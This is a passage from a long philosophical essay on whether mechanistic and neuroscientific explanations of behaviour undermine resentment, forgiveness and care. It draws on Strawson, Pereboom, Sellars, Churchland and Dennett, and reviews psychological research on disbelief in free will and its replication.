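P. F. Strawson answered this kind of demand by arguing that nobody can coherently say what ultimate responsibility would be, so justice cannot require it. His son Galen agrees that ultimate responsibility is impossible and concludes that nobody ultimately deserves blame. Whichever of them is right, neuroscience would not give the man a reason to stop resenting Graham. Galen Strawson says that his argument works whether or not determinism is true, and that anyone can follow it without doing any science.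 If it succeeds, the man's anger was already unwarranted before anyone scanned Graham's brain. A detailed causal story might still make the argument more persuasive, because it makes it easier to imagine that Graham is who he is by luck.

### Could people stop?

P. F. Strawson's second defence was that nobody could keep up the objective attitude towards everyone, whatever theory recommended it. He thought our commitment to ordinary relationships goes too deep, and that having such relationships means being open to resentment and gratitude. If we are incapable of giving up these attitudes, he says, it is useless to ask whether doing so would be rational.

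Russell (1992) weakens this defence in *Strawson's Way of Naturalizing Responsibility* by distinguishing the general tendency to feel resentment from particular instances of it. People may be unable to lose the tendency, much as they can't lose the tendency to feel fear. It doesn't follow that they must go on feeling any particular resentment, or that any particular resentment is justified. Russell imagines discovering that someone has secretly manipulated and conditioned everybody. We would still be prone to resentment, but we might judge every instance of it mistaken.

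Galen Strawson (2026) says in *Freedom and Commitment* that we may be unable to stop believing that we are free, even if we are not. He doubts that his father found the main source of this belief, and suggests that it comes less from our reactions to other people than from our experience of making choices. On that view, someone who had stopped blaming other people might still feel wholly responsible when making his own decisions.

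Pereboom (2009), in *Free Will, Love, and Anger*, borrows the philosopher Shaun Nichols's distinction between immediate emotional reactions and those that last long enough for reflection to influence them. He expects that even a convinced free will sceptic would feel a flash of anger when wronged, but could often reduce the anger that remains. Galen Strawson described something similar in the interview. He said that if someone killed one of his children, he would probably want revenge, but the feeling would fade and only the grief would last. We can therefore infer little from the man's fury on the telephone about whether he must still be furious next year. How much people's behaviour changes when they come to doubt free will is a question for experiments.

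### What would people lose with resentment?

P. F. Strawson thought that we can't choose whether to keep the reactive attitudes. If we could, he argued, it would be rational to decide by the gains and losses to human life, whether or not determinism is true. He expected the losses from giving them up to be very large, because he thought that always viewing people objectively would leave us isolated.

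Pereboom agrees that the objective attitude would harm relationships, but he denies that giving up blame would lead to it. He thinks that, given our best physical theories, we probably lack the kind of freedom that basic desert requires. Someone who deserves blame in the basic sense deserves it simply for having knowingly done wrong, whatever good or harm the blame may do. Moral anger presupposes basic desert, and people commonly appeal to desert to justify the pain their anger inflicts. If nobody deserves blame in this sense, desert can't justify the harm to people like Graham, and that harm has to be counted when weighing gains and losses.

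Pereboom thinks other emotions can serve many of the purposes of anger. He describes parents whose son has driven drunk and injured a pedestrian. Without being angry, they may be intensely sad and worried that he will do it again, and telling him so may be an effective way to change his behaviour. The man could likewise tell Graham that he is hurt, that he is sorry to see what Graham has become, and that he fears for whoever confides in Graham next. He would not be treating Graham as a case to manage, because he would be giving him reasons and expecting him to understand them.

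Nichols doubts that sadness would work as well, and cites experiments by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. In a typical game, each of four anonymous players could put money into a common fund. Contributions benefited the group but cost the contributor. In one experiment, the players went ten rounds unable to punish anyone, and by the end they were contributing less than 20 per cent. Then they were allowed to pay to have money deducted from other players. Contributions immediately jumped to over 60 per cent and reached 90 per cent within a few more rounds. Fehr and Gächter believe that anger drives people to punish and that fear of provoking it keeps others cooperating.

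Pereboom replies that anger is hard to adjust to the size of the offence, and that people would rather others cooperated from moral conviction than from fear. He also doesn't object to fines as deterrents. The experiment supports him in one respect he doesn't mention. The players were strangers who could fine one another but, unlike two friends of twenty years, couldn't say they were hurt or disappointed, so the results compare fines with silence and don't test his substitutes for anger.

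Pereboom's later chapter *Love and Freedom* argues that love can survive the loss of blame, and adds moral protest to hurt, disappointment, sorrow and concern as ways of responding to a wrong. A review of his book *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that his models for protest without anger are Gandhi and Martin Luther King. Other philosophers doubt that love would survive intact, and *In Defense of Love Internalism* defends P. F. Strawson's view that mutual adult love depends on responsibility. Part of the disagreement is about which parts of love matter. The man can be fond of Graham and want Graham's daughter to recover without judging what Graham deserves. His gratitude for the winter when Graham drove him to work every day is harder to preserve, because it gives Graham credit for choosing to be kind. Pereboom would replace it with gladness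 that the kindness happened. That would be a real loss, but much smaller than the isolation Strawson feared.

Graham would also lose something. McGeer, in *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism*, argues that resentment concerns what someone can do in future as well as what he has done. By getting angry, the man shows Graham that he still thinks him capable of doing better. Graham might apologise, explain himself or angrily deny everything, and even a denial would show that he recognises the man's demand. McGeer thinks such exchanges help people develop and maintain their moral abilities. Someone whom others only managed, however kindly, would miss out on these exchanges. She adds that we still have moral regard for people we exempt from resentment, so this loss, too, is compatible with care.

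Such an exchange doesn't seem to require basic desert. Protest, as Pereboom describes it, also addresses the wrongdoer and invites a reply, so he could accept most of what McGeer says without the anger.

Allais (2013), in *Freedom and Forgiveness*, argues that forgiveness makes sense only from the participant view. We may praise a clock for being reliable, but we don't credit it with good will. From the objective view, a person's record resembles the clock's. If Graham betrays a man's confidence, the man can revise his estimate of the chance that Graham will betray another. If he forgave Graham, he would still believe that Graham did wrong and had no excuse, but he would stop letting the betrayal govern how he feels about him. Allais says we can forgive because we see people as more than the sum of their psychological states, with a continuing capacity to choose that their beliefs and desires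 don't determine.

That is a stronger idea of freedom than P. F. Strawson wanted, and forgiveness may not need it. The man could forgive Graham because he thinks people can come to see what they have done and act differently. Ordinary causes in a healthy brain make this possible. Whichever account is right, forgiveness requires a wrong that the other person is answerable for. If the tumour explains why Graham went to the manager, the man has nothing to forgive him for, though he can still sit with Graham at the hospital.

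## Can the same person be both an agent and a collection of particles?

The neuroscientists explained what Graham's healthy brain had done by saying that he remembered something told to him in confidence, noticed that a promotion was coming up and thought about his friend. These are all things that people do. The neuroscientists could instead have described only the cells that fired, or only the particles in those cells, but particles don't remember or betray anything. If the description of the particles left nothing out, it is hard to see what the description of Graham remembering and thinking could be about.

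In *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, Wilfrid Sellars (1962) thought that no modern philosopher could avoid this problem. He argued that people now have two pictures of themselves, each meant to be complete.

Sellars used the term "manifest image" for the picture in which people first became aware of themselves as people, and which they have refined ever since. It includes careful observation and even statistics, so a researcher who finds that people sleep badly after losing their jobs is still working within it. She leaves it when she explains observable things in terms of unobservable ones, such as molecules. If scientists combined all such explanations, they would have the scientific image, in which a human being is a complex physical system. They haven't finished it, and Sellars regarded both images as idealisations, like the physicist's frictionless body.

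The basic objects of the manifest image are persons. Sellars imagines an earlier version in which everything was a person. If the wind blew down a house, people thought it had either decided to or acted thoughtlessly, and that someone might have persuaded it not to. Later they credited the wind with only habits and impulses, and eventually they stopped seeing its blowing as an action. Sellars insists that this was more than the loss of a superstition, because people had originally understood being a tree as one way of being a person, much as being a triangle is one way of being a plane figure. He mentions the fear that science is now taking personhood away from people, as earlier ages took it from the wind, but he thinks the fear is mistaken.

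Sellars thinks the manifest image and the scientific image compete. Scientists build their theories from what they see on dials and tell one another, so the scientific image depends on the manifest one for its evidence. Yet the scientific image is meant to be the whole truth. Philosophers who treat particles as mere devices for calculating what ordinary objects will do regard the manifest image as the whole truth instead.

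Both descriptions of a person could be true, as a forest is also a number of trees. Sellars accepts this kind of answer for ladders, because being a ladder is just a matter of how the pieces of wood are shaped and arranged. He rejects it for a pink ice cube, because the cube looks pink all the way through, however small a region one picks, and no arrangement of colourless particles seems to add up to that. He concludes that the scientific image is the truer one and that the pink cube is how a system of particles appears to us. His argument assumes that every property of a whole consists of the properties and relations of its parts, and he admits that this assumption needs a defence he does not give.

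Thoughts are easier to fit into a physical account of people than colours. Someone following a chess game by telegraph can know that White has moved a pawn without knowing what the pawn looks like, because a pawn is whatever plays a pawn's part in the game. Sellars argues that people also identify thoughts by the part they play, so nothing prevents a thought from being a process in the brain. Sensations are harder to explain this way because they seem as uniform as the pink of the cube, while nervous tissue consists of separate cells. He hoped that a later physics, based on something other than particles, could include them. On Sellars's view, Graham's plan to see the manager could easily be a brain process, but his headache is a harder case, and the headache matters more to anyone who is sorry for him.

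### An intention to add

According to Sellars, even a science with room for sensations would leave out persons. He believed it was logically impossible to define "person" and "duty" in the way that chemists can, in principle, define a compound in terms of its atoms, though he offered only clues to a proof. When we say that Graham wanted a promotion and ought to have kept quiet, we describe him, but we also express what the members of a community intend towards one another. On this account, "We do not pass on what a friend tells us in confidence" expresses a shared intention rather than a report or a prediction, and to treat Graham as a person is to count him as one of the "we".

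Sellars therefore says that the language of persons needs to be "joined to" the scientific image, not reconciled with it. Suppose a physiologist rewrote the rule about confidences, describing the friend, the secret and the telling in terms of brains and sound waves. Nobody could use the result at work, but it would still begin with "we shall not". Sellars conceded that, for the time being, people could join the two only in imagination.

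If he is right, no physical description can refute the claim that Graham is a person, because the claim expresses an intention rather than a competing description. But the intention doesn't follow from a physical description either, so someone who understood Graham's brain perfectly could leave him out of the "we" without making a factual mistake.

Sellars also defines the widest community as everyone with whom one can have a meaningful conversation. A newborn can't have one yet, and neither can Batson's unconscious accident victim, but people care about both. His account explains respect and resentment better than it explains concern for someone's welfare.

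### Could beliefs go the way of alchemy?

Philosophers later used another of Sellars's ideas to argue against persons. He suggested that people understand their own minds through a kind of theory inherited from their culture, not by looking directly inside. He thought the theory was correct, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that later philosophers noticed that if it is a theory, it could be false.

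In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Churchland (1981) argues that our everyday way of explaining people by their beliefs and desires is a theory, and probably a false one. He calls it folk psychology and finds rough laws in it, such as that anyone who fears that something is so wants it not to be so. He grants that people predict one another remarkably well with such laws. But he objects that folk psychology doesn't explain sleep, memory, mental illness or how a fielder catches a ball on the run, that it has barely improved since Sophocles, and that its categories don't fit into the growing body of physics, biology and neuroscience. He adds that people once applied folk psychology to all of nature, including the wind and the trees, and have applied it to less and less since.

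He claims only that elimination is a serious possibility, and he sketches what might follow. In one scenario, neuroscientists describe brain states as "solids" in a space of four or five dimensions. A sincerely asserted sentence turns out to be a thin projection of such a solid, like a shadow on a wall. People might still talk about beliefs out of habit. In another scenario, implanted transmitters connect people's brains directly, and speech dies out. People then understand one another as the two halves of a single brain do, "intimately and efficiently, but not propositionally". They have no use for the word "belief", but nothing suggests that they are cold, and they might be better than we are at noticing when someone is in trouble.

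Functionalists object that "belief" names a role that many materials could fill, so no discovery about brain cells could show that nothing fills it. Churchland answers with a story about alchemists, who thought a spirit called mercury made metals shiny and easy to melt. When chemistry threatened this theory, they could have said that "having the spirit of mercury" only meant tending to shine and melt, whatever the metal was made of. This defence would have saved alchemy, so it can't be enough to save folk psychology. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because in Churchland's own telling the alchemists owed their results more to craft than to theory, whereas he accepts that people predict one another by attributing beliefs and desires.

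Another objection is that folk psychology sets a standard of rational thought, and a theory of neurons cannot replace a standard. Churchland replies that folk psychology relates beliefs by logic just as the gas law relates pressure to volume by arithmetic. Neither is a standard in itself, and the value of some patterns of belief comes from us. A better science might even lead us to better standards. This is a fair answer about standards of reasoning, but it doesn't address Sellars's point about intentions, because people who no longer described one another as having beliefs would still have to decide whether to keep one another's secrets.

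Critics also accuse Churchland of refuting himself, since he seems to believe that there are no beliefs. He borrows a reply from the philosopher Patricia Churchland. A seventeenth-century vitalist could have objected that anyone who denied that living things contain a vital spirit must be dead if he was right. In both cases the critic assumes the theory in dispute.

van der Burg and Eardley (2000), in *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat*, attack his starting point. They think his argument is valid but that folk psychology isn't an empirical theory, so its failures as a theory don't count against it. They add that he relies on a hidden promise about what neuroscience will deliver. One need not go as far as they do to doubt his list of failures. The brother wants to know why the man won't answer the phone, and he has lost nothing if the answer doesn't also explain sleep.

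Churchland challenges the concepts of belief and desire, but much of care is a response to pain. In an essay reprinted in *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1981) argues that the ordinary concept of pain is inconsistent. People assume both that nobody can be wrong about being in pain and that pain is essentially awful, yet some patients on morphine sincerely report intense pain that isn't awful at all. No theory could satisfy every such intuition, but Dennett calls it outrageous to conclude that nobody has ever been in pain, because "human suffering and pain cannot be whisked out of existence by such an argument". He would rather revise the concept and let brain scientists find out which states normally have pain's effects. He is therefore willing to give up common beliefs about pain while still accepting that people suffer, which is what moves others to care for them.

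### Does one explanation push out the other?

Churchland expects a better theory to replace the old one wholesale. *Mechanism and Responsibility* deals with the more common worry that mechanistic explanations replace it piece by piece. If someone seems to kick another person on purpose, but a doctor shows that an epileptic discharge made his leg muscles contract, we stop asking why he did it and stop blaming him. The philosopher John Hospers generalised from such cases, saying that the more fully we know the causes of people's behaviour, the more we tend to excuse them.

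Strander, in *Tropism and Equivocation*, lays out the argument that Dennett has to defeat. It holds that mechanistic explanations can cover all human movement, and that they rule out the intentional stance wherever they apply. Moral attitudes presuppose the intentional stance, and moral responsibility requires moral attitudes. Dennett accepts all of this except the claim that mechanistic explanations rule out the intentional stance. He thinks that claim is appealing because of examples with very simple mechanisms, as the earlier case of the man who couldn't say "father" illustrated.

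Alasdair MacIntyre had given a reason to think that simplicity doesn't matter. He said that behaviour is rational only if a relevant consideration can change it. If a new argument is enough to change Graham's mind, then his glands, or any other causes that operate regardless of his thinking, can't already have settled what he will do.

Dennett thinks the underlying worry is that mechanisms are rigid, and illustrates it with a digger wasp. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of her burrow, goes in to check that all is well, and comes out to pull the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the edge and checks the burrow again. She does this every time the cricket is moved, and never pulls it straight in. Dennett concedes that every finite mechanism, including a human brain, must miss some relevant considerations,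 as the wasp does. He infers only the uncontroversial point that people are imperfectly rational.

Strander objects that MacIntyre asked only that rational behaviour respond to some relevant consideration, while Dennett answers as though MacIntyre had asked that it respond to every one. But the weaker requirement is easier for a mechanism to meet. Suppose a colleague had told Graham, on his way to the meeting, that the promotion had already gone to someone else. Graham might well have turned back, whereas the epileptic man's leg would have kicked whatever anyone told him. A complete account of Graham's brain would have to include how the news reached him and what it changed, so his thinking would be one of the causes of what he did.

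### The Martians and the dinner guest

Two explanations can be compatible even if only one of them describes something real. Someone could accept everything so far and still say that people talk of beliefs only because they aren't clever enough to do the physics. An engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need to say that it wants the room warmer, and a clever enough observer might not need to say that people want or believe anything.

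The philosopher Robert Nozick first put this objection to Dennett, using the Martians who can predict people from physics alone. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) imagines a contest between one of these Martians and a human.

The two contestants are watching Mrs Gardner's kitchen when the telephone rings. She answers, calls the other person "dear", and asks whether they are really coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way and to drive carefully. The human contestant predicts that, within an hour, a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle in a paper bag.

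The Martian makes the same prediction, but it has to work out the path of the car and of everything that might meet it. Five miles from the house, the car slows down at an intersection and avoids another vehicle, whose course the Martian has had to calculate over hundreds of metres. The human knows nothing about the intersection. His success looks like magic to the Martian, which can't see how he could know that the body that got out at the shop would get back into the car.

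He knew because he understood what the caller was trying to do. If there had been roadworks, the caller would probably have gone another way. If the first shop had been shut, the caller would have tried another. In either case, the car would still have arrived with the wine. Dennett makes the same point about a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians can predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords, but they miss a real pattern unless they also see that countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

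Dennett himself points out a flaw in the story. A Martian that enters a contest with someone already treats him as a being who wants to win. To avoid this, Dennett suggests disguising the human contestant as a Martian. He also concludes that beings that predict, observe and communicate must take the intentional stance towards themselves and one another, so the Martians must have the idea of a belief, even if they don't apply it to us.

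A listener in Oxford also objected that the Martian could include its opponent in the calculation and predict what he would predict, so nothing he said would surprise it. Dennett agreed but replied that the Martian would see the right answer emerge word by word, as if on a Ouija board, and would have no idea how a body with so little information could have produced it.

The Martian could also calculate what would have happened if the caller had taken any of a million other roads, and be right about all of them. But it would still lack a reason to group those million cases together and leave others out. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* illustrates this advantage of the intentional stance with an animal that looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers exactly those behaviours. They belong together because the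 animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it some.

So the example establishes that the pattern is objective, because people can choose whether to take the intentional stance but not how well it works. Dennett excludes trivial successes. We could correctly predict that a lectern won't move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but everyone already knew it wouldn't move. From Mrs Gardner's call, the human being learns something he had no other practical way of finding out.

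### Is a useful pattern a real one?

A method can work and still be wrong about what exists. Sailors can steer by imagining that the stars are fixed to a sphere that turns around the earth, though there is no such sphere. The philosopher W. V. Quine took a similar view of belief and desire. Dennett (1988) recalls in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* that Quine admitted daily life couldn't do without them, but called talk of them an "essentially dramatic idiom". Sellars also had an answer for anyone who defended the manifest image by its success. He said the scientific image could explain that success by showing that manifest objects are similar enough in structure to the real ones.

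In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to explain why describing a person as an agent is more than a convenience. He counts a pattern as real if someone can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item, even if the description contains a few mistakes. His main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. One group of five squares, called a glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal after every four steps. A computer can run the game square by square without using the concept of a glider, but a person who has noticed gliders can predict at once that this one will be a hundred squares further along the diagonal after four hundred steps, unless it hits something.

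On this view, beliefs and desires relate to particles roughly as gliders relate to squares. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* extends the idea to the rest of Sellars's manifest image, arguing that people learn about their surroundings by extracting such patterns from sensory input.

The sailors' sphere shows how far this answers Quine. The stars do rise and set in regular arcs, and that pattern is as real as any, but the sailors are wrong about what produces it. Dennett makes the same distinction about people. He has no doubt that behaviour has the pattern which talk of beliefs describes. He treats it as an open question whether the brain contains a matching set of parts, one for each belief, and only guesses that something of the kind will prove correct. Churchland could accept the pattern in behaviour and deny the matching parts, since in his own scenario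 a sentence still carries some information about the solid behind it. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether a belief has to be a separate part of the brain. Dennett thinks that having a belief is just being predictable in the right way. He accepts that, as a result, there may be no fact about exactly what people believe when they deceive themselves.

Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how much realism this amounts to, and proposes a stricter test based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If a short program can do the translating, the pattern belongs to the system. With a long enough codebook, one could read the caller's plans into the movements of a cloud, but the plans would come from the codebook, not the cloud. The test is a better reply to Quine than brevity of prediction alone, because it depends less on what the observer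 happens to find convenient.

Predictive usefulness is an odd basis for care in any case. A patient who is awake but completely paralysed may be in great pain, yet she does almost nothing for anyone to predict. Dennett could say that the pattern includes what she would do if she could move. That seems true, but it isn't why her pain matters. His account is most convincing for plans and opinions, and it adds little to what Sellars said about how suffering feels.

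Suppose the Martian studies telephone calls until it can predict dinner guests as easily as its opponent does. It would then understand what the caller wants and believes, but it might still not care whether the car crashes. Dennett's hunter similarly understands the tiger he means to shoot. In *Conditions of Personhood*, Dennett adds that a person must be able to return the attitude that others take toward them. The caller can do this, but that gives the Martian no motive to take that attitude in the first place.

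## Does believing that people's choices are caused make us less kind?

The brother started explaining Graham's brain because he hoped it would make the man less angry. Spinoza's argument in the *Ethics* (1677) supports this hope. He argued that we feel more hatred toward someone who harms us if we imagine that he acted freely, and that such feelings weaken once we understand that things had to happen as they did. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky reaches a similar conclusion in *Determined* (2023), arguing that biology and environment leave no room for free choice. IFLScience's *Humans have no free will according to one scientist* quotes his complaint that the world is unfair because we reward and punish people "for things they have no control over".

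Others have feared that people would stop restraining themselves if they stopped believing in free will. Jean-Paul Sartre wrote that we are always ready to take refuge in determinism when freedom weighs on us or when we need an excuse.

Both predictions could be true, because Spinoza was thinking about how we feel towards people who have hurt us, and Sartre about what we excuse in ourselves. Reading Sapolsky might lead the man to forgive Graham, and also to cheat on his tax return because he finds it easier to excuse himself.

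Psychologists have tested both predictions, usually by giving people a short text arguing that free will is an illusion. Someone can understand people mechanistically without denying free will, as compatibilists do. But many of the texts use mechanism to argue against free will, so the experiments show how people respond to the two ideas together.

### Cheating, helping and hot sauce

The experiments began with Vohs and Schooler (2008), in *The Value of Believing in Free Will*. They gave 30 undergraduates one of two passages from a book by the Nobel laureate Francis Crick. One passage said that scientists now recognise free will as an illusion, and the other discussed consciousness without mentioning free will. The students then did 20 mental sums on a computer. The experimenter told them that a fault would make each answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and that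 nobody would know whether they had pressed it. Students who had read the passage against free will let the answer appear 14 times on average, and the others just under 10 times.

In this task, a student could cheat by doing nothing, so the passage might have made people passive rather than dishonest. Vohs and Schooler therefore ran another experiment, with 122 students, in which cheating took some effort. Some students spent a minute thinking about each of 15 determinist statements, such as "we are biological computers". Others read statements in favour of free will, or neutral facts. They then attempted 15 problems from a graduate admissions test, at a dollar for each correct answer. The experimenter pretended to have a meeting and left the students to mark their own answers, shred them and pay themselves from an envelope. Those who had read the determinist statements took more money than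 the others, and more than students in two further groups whose answers the experimenter marked herself.

Because the students shredded their answers, Vohs and Schooler knew only how much each small group had taken. They acknowledged that one or two people in a group might have done all the cheating. In their corrected statistics, the determinist readers still took significantly more than everyone else combined, but the overall comparison of the five conditions (p = 0.068) narrowly missed psychologists' usual threshold of p < 0.05.

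Baumeister, Masicampo and DeWall (2009) tested kindness more directly in *Prosocial Benefits of Feeling Free*. People who had read statements against free will said they would be less willing to help in imagined situations. In another experiment, participants prepared a snack for someone who disliked spicy food, and those who had read such statements served more hot sauce. By 2012, the evidence seemed strong enough that *Believing versus disbelieving in free will*, a review of the research, listed dishonesty, selfishness, aggression and unhelpfulness among the effects of disbelief.

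### What survived replication

Other psychologists then had trouble getting the same results. In *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues (2020) tried five times to reproduce the cheating experiments, with nearly 2,500 participants in all, and registered their plans in advance for four of the five. Most of the attempts failed, and even changing people's beliefs about free will proved harder than the earlier work had suggested. In *Not the free will worth looking for*, Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) likewise found that weakening belief in free will had no effect on moral behaviour, blame or punishment.

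In *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* (2022), Genschow, Cracco and colleagues combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. The team included Schooler, who had helped run the original cheating experiments. They expressed each result as g, the difference between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call a g of about 0.2 small and one of about 0.5 medium.

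| What changed after people read against free will | Experiments | Average effect (g) | After correction for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.33 or −0.31 |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | 0.17 | 0.06 or 0.13 |
| Antisocial behaviour, including cheating and unhelpfulness | 23 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Cheating alone | 8 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Severity of punishment | 9 | −0.15 | 0 |

The correction matters because results from small experiments vary widely by chance, and if researchers publish mainly the striking ones, the average published effect will be too large. Genschow and colleagues found that the large effects on conduct came mostly from small experiments. They used two methods to estimate what a perfectly precise experiment would find, and both gave zero for conduct. The effects on cheating and punishment were not statistically significant even before the correction.

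There were too few experiments on cheating or punishment for the correction to be very reliable. Genschow and colleagues also examined 49 experiments that had reported significant effects on behaviour, attitudes or thinking. They found weak evidence that at least one of these effects was real, but that evidence disappeared when they removed the strongest result. They concluded that there was insufficient evidence for any effect on conduct, which does not show that there is none.

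One reason for the lack of effect may be that the texts barely changed what people believed, and even that small change faded during the session. People may also have reasons for not stealing that have nothing to do with free will. Either way, the findings are reassuring about the effect of reading an article by Sapolsky. They are much weaker evidence about someone who has been convinced of his view for twenty years, and Genschow and colleagues say that repeated exposure might have effects that a single text does not.

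### Control and blame

The psychologist Bernard Weiner developed a theory of why some explanations calm people down. He argued that when something goes wrong for someone, we ask whether that person could have controlled the cause. If we think they could have, we hold them responsible, feel angry and are less inclined to help; otherwise, we feel sympathy and are more inclined to help. In a 1980 study, he asked students to imagine a classmate who wanted to borrow lecture notes. The students were more willing to lend them to a classmate who had eye trouble than to one who had gone to the beach.

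A trip to the beach has causes too, but students don't normally conclude that their classmate couldn't have stayed away. If Weiner is right, a mechanistic explanation will reduce anger only when it persuades people that someone lacked control. Graham's tumour might persuade them of this, as with Strawson's exemptions, but an account of his brain when healthy might not.

In *Free will and punishment*, Shariff and colleagues (2014) found that even a general argument could make people more lenient. Participants who read Crick's passage against free will recommended about five years in prison for a fictional killer, while others recommended about ten. In another experiment, reading articles about how the brain produces behaviour also reduced support for retribution, meaning punishment that makes offenders suffer because they deserve it. So did taking a university neuroscience course, although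 students choose their courses and may have differed in other ways. Survey research covered in Scientific American found that people who doubted free will supported retribution less than others did, but supported punishment for practical purposes just as much.

These results should be weighed against the nine punishment experiments in the meta-analysis, which leaned towards leniency but did not establish it. The meta-analysis also describes a study in which Genschow and others gave professional judges a text arguing against free will. The judges' belief in free will weakened, but their sentencing decisions stayed the same.

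Judges seem to respond to biological evidence about a particular offender. Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012), in *The Double-Edged Sword*, asked 181 American state judges to sentence a fictional man who had committed a violent assault. All the judges read that an expert had diagnosed him as a psychopath, and some also read testimony about the genetic and neurological causes of his condition. The testimony reduced the average sentence from 13.9 years to 12.8 and made judges more likely to mention mitigating factors. But both averages were well above the roughly nine years these judges normally gave for such an assault. A biological cause can make an offender seem less blameworthy but also more dangerous, because it may be hard to change, and in this experiment the first effect was slightly stronger.

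A person's history can have a similar effect. *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries* (Walton, Kirkland and Bastian, 2026) describes research by Gill and Cerce (2017) in which people read about an office bully's difficult past. Readers became less punitive when the story made them think he had had little control over the kind of person he became. Gill and Cerce distinguish this from control over what someone does now. A reader can believe that the bully could have stayed quiet on a particular occasion and also that he never chose to become a bully.

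Galen Strawson's argument about ultimate responsibility depends on the same thought, applied to everyone. The general claim that nobody creates his own character moves few people, but many will soften toward a bully when they hear what happened to him at nine. Gill and Cerce found that such stories reduced spite without necessarily reducing support for punishment that would prevent further harm.

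### Forgiveness in recent experiments

Most of this research concerned strangers in stories. Aaron Walton and Brock Bastian, psychologists at the University of Melbourne, asked people about real grievances instead. Walton summarised the results in Rationale's *Accepting free will doesn't exist may make us less hateful and ashamed* (2026). In one experiment, 262 people wrote about a time when someone had hurt them. Those who read arguments against free will were more forgiving and felt less hatred than those who read arguments for it, but they still agreed that the other person was responsible and at fault.

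In a second experiment, 260 people wrote about a time when they had hurt someone else. Those who read a text arguing against free will forgave themselves more, by 0.36 standard deviations according to the University of Melbourne's *Memory, learning, personality and beliefs*. Walton counts this as a benefit because shame is associated with depression and anxiety, but acknowledges that people who forgive themselves too easily may have less reason to change. If Graham read the same text, he might stop feeling guilty before he had apologised.

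These effects may be smaller than they appear. The comparison group in the self-forgiveness experiment read arguments *for* free will, so some of the difference may have come from that group becoming harder on themselves. In the meta-analysis, the gap in belief was 0.42 when the comparison group had read in favour of free will and 0.18 when it had read something neutral. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Walton is not neutral either, and fervently believes that debunking free will could greatly improve human wellbeing, according to the University of Melbourne's *Unravelling the illusion*.

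Walton and colleagues avoided the problem of artificial texts by measuring what 8,917 people in 44 countries already believed. Participants read ten short confessions of everyday wrongs, such as keeping too much change or denting a parked car and driving off, and rated from one to seven how much each person deserved punishment. People who believed more strongly in free will gave harsher ratings, by about a tenth of a point for each standard deviation of belief after allowing for age, gender, religion and politics. The importance of religion in a person's life made a larger difference. In a survey in Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom, *Exploring Free Will Beliefs and Attitudes Towards Punishment*, belief in free will also predicted harsher sentences for a serious crime but explained only a modest part of the variation.

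Surveys like these can't show that the belief causes the harshness. People who want offenders to suffer may keep believing in free will because it justifies what they want. Still, the recent work all points towards a modest version of Spinoza's prediction. Doubting free will probably makes people a little less angry at those they blame, and little evidence still supports the warning that it makes people dishonest or cruel.

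### Less blame and more care

A juror who recommends five years instead of ten may feel sorry for the defendant, or may see him as a faulty machine and feel neither hatred nor care, so the shorter sentence doesn't show whether the juror cares about him. Forgiveness is a slightly better guide to care, but a person can also stop hating someone by no longer thinking about him. *Agency, justice, and morality*, a recent paper on free will and the belief that people get what they deserve, includes compassion among the effects that researchers still need to study.

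Helping is closer to care, although people also help to look good or to relieve their own distress. Genschow and colleagues included helping in their analysis of antisocial behaviour by counting less help as more antisocial. Their corrected estimate was zero, which gives no sign that reading arguments against free will makes people more or less helpful.

Belief in dualism, the idea that the mind is separate from the body, may matter more than belief in free will. In 2023, Genschow repeated two of the studies by Baumeister and colleagues and again found that people who believed in free will were more willing to help, but dualism was the best predictor. A mechanistic understanding of people challenges dualism more directly than it challenges free will, but this correlation doesn't show that such an understanding weakens care. Religious people, for example, might be more likely both to believe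 in souls and to say they would help a stranger. The texts against free will also weakened belief in dualism, by about as much as they weakened belief in free will, but helpfulness did not reliably change.

Believing less in free will may also make people less grateful. MacKenzie, Vohs and Baumeister (2014) reported this effect from four studies in *You Didn't Have to Do That*, but Genschow and colleagues found too few experiments on gratitude to check it. Spinoza said that we feel both more love and more hate towards someone we imagine to be free. If he was right, a text that helped the man to hate Graham less for the betrayal might also make him less thankful for the winter of lifts to work.

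Weiner's theory implies that we feel more sympathy for someone in trouble when we think the cause was beyond their control, but Spinoza thought that seeing a misfortune as necessary makes us pity it less. He wrote that nobody pities a baby for being unable to walk or talk, because we regard infancy as natural and necessary. If most people were born as adults and only a few as babies, he argued, everyone would pity the babies.

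The example doesn't settle the question, since babies do well enough without walking, and people still pity a baby in pain. But it illustrates how a mechanistic view could reduce care without making anyone crueller. If a man lost his job and his brother came to see his sleeplessness and temper as simply what happens to men who lose their jobs, the brother might stop blaming him for snapping, but also stop thinking that anything was wrong. Spinoza didn't regard the loss of pity as a moral loss, because he thought a reasonable person would help without it.

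## Do biological explanations of mental illness reduce empathy for patients?

Two months after losing his job, the man still sleeps badly and no longer enjoys anything. His brother persuades him to see a psychiatrist, who diagnoses major depression. She could explain it by his brain chemistry and family history of depression, or by the dismissal, Graham's betrayal and a father who measured people by their wages. Both explanations could be true, but the one she has in mind might affect how she feels about him.

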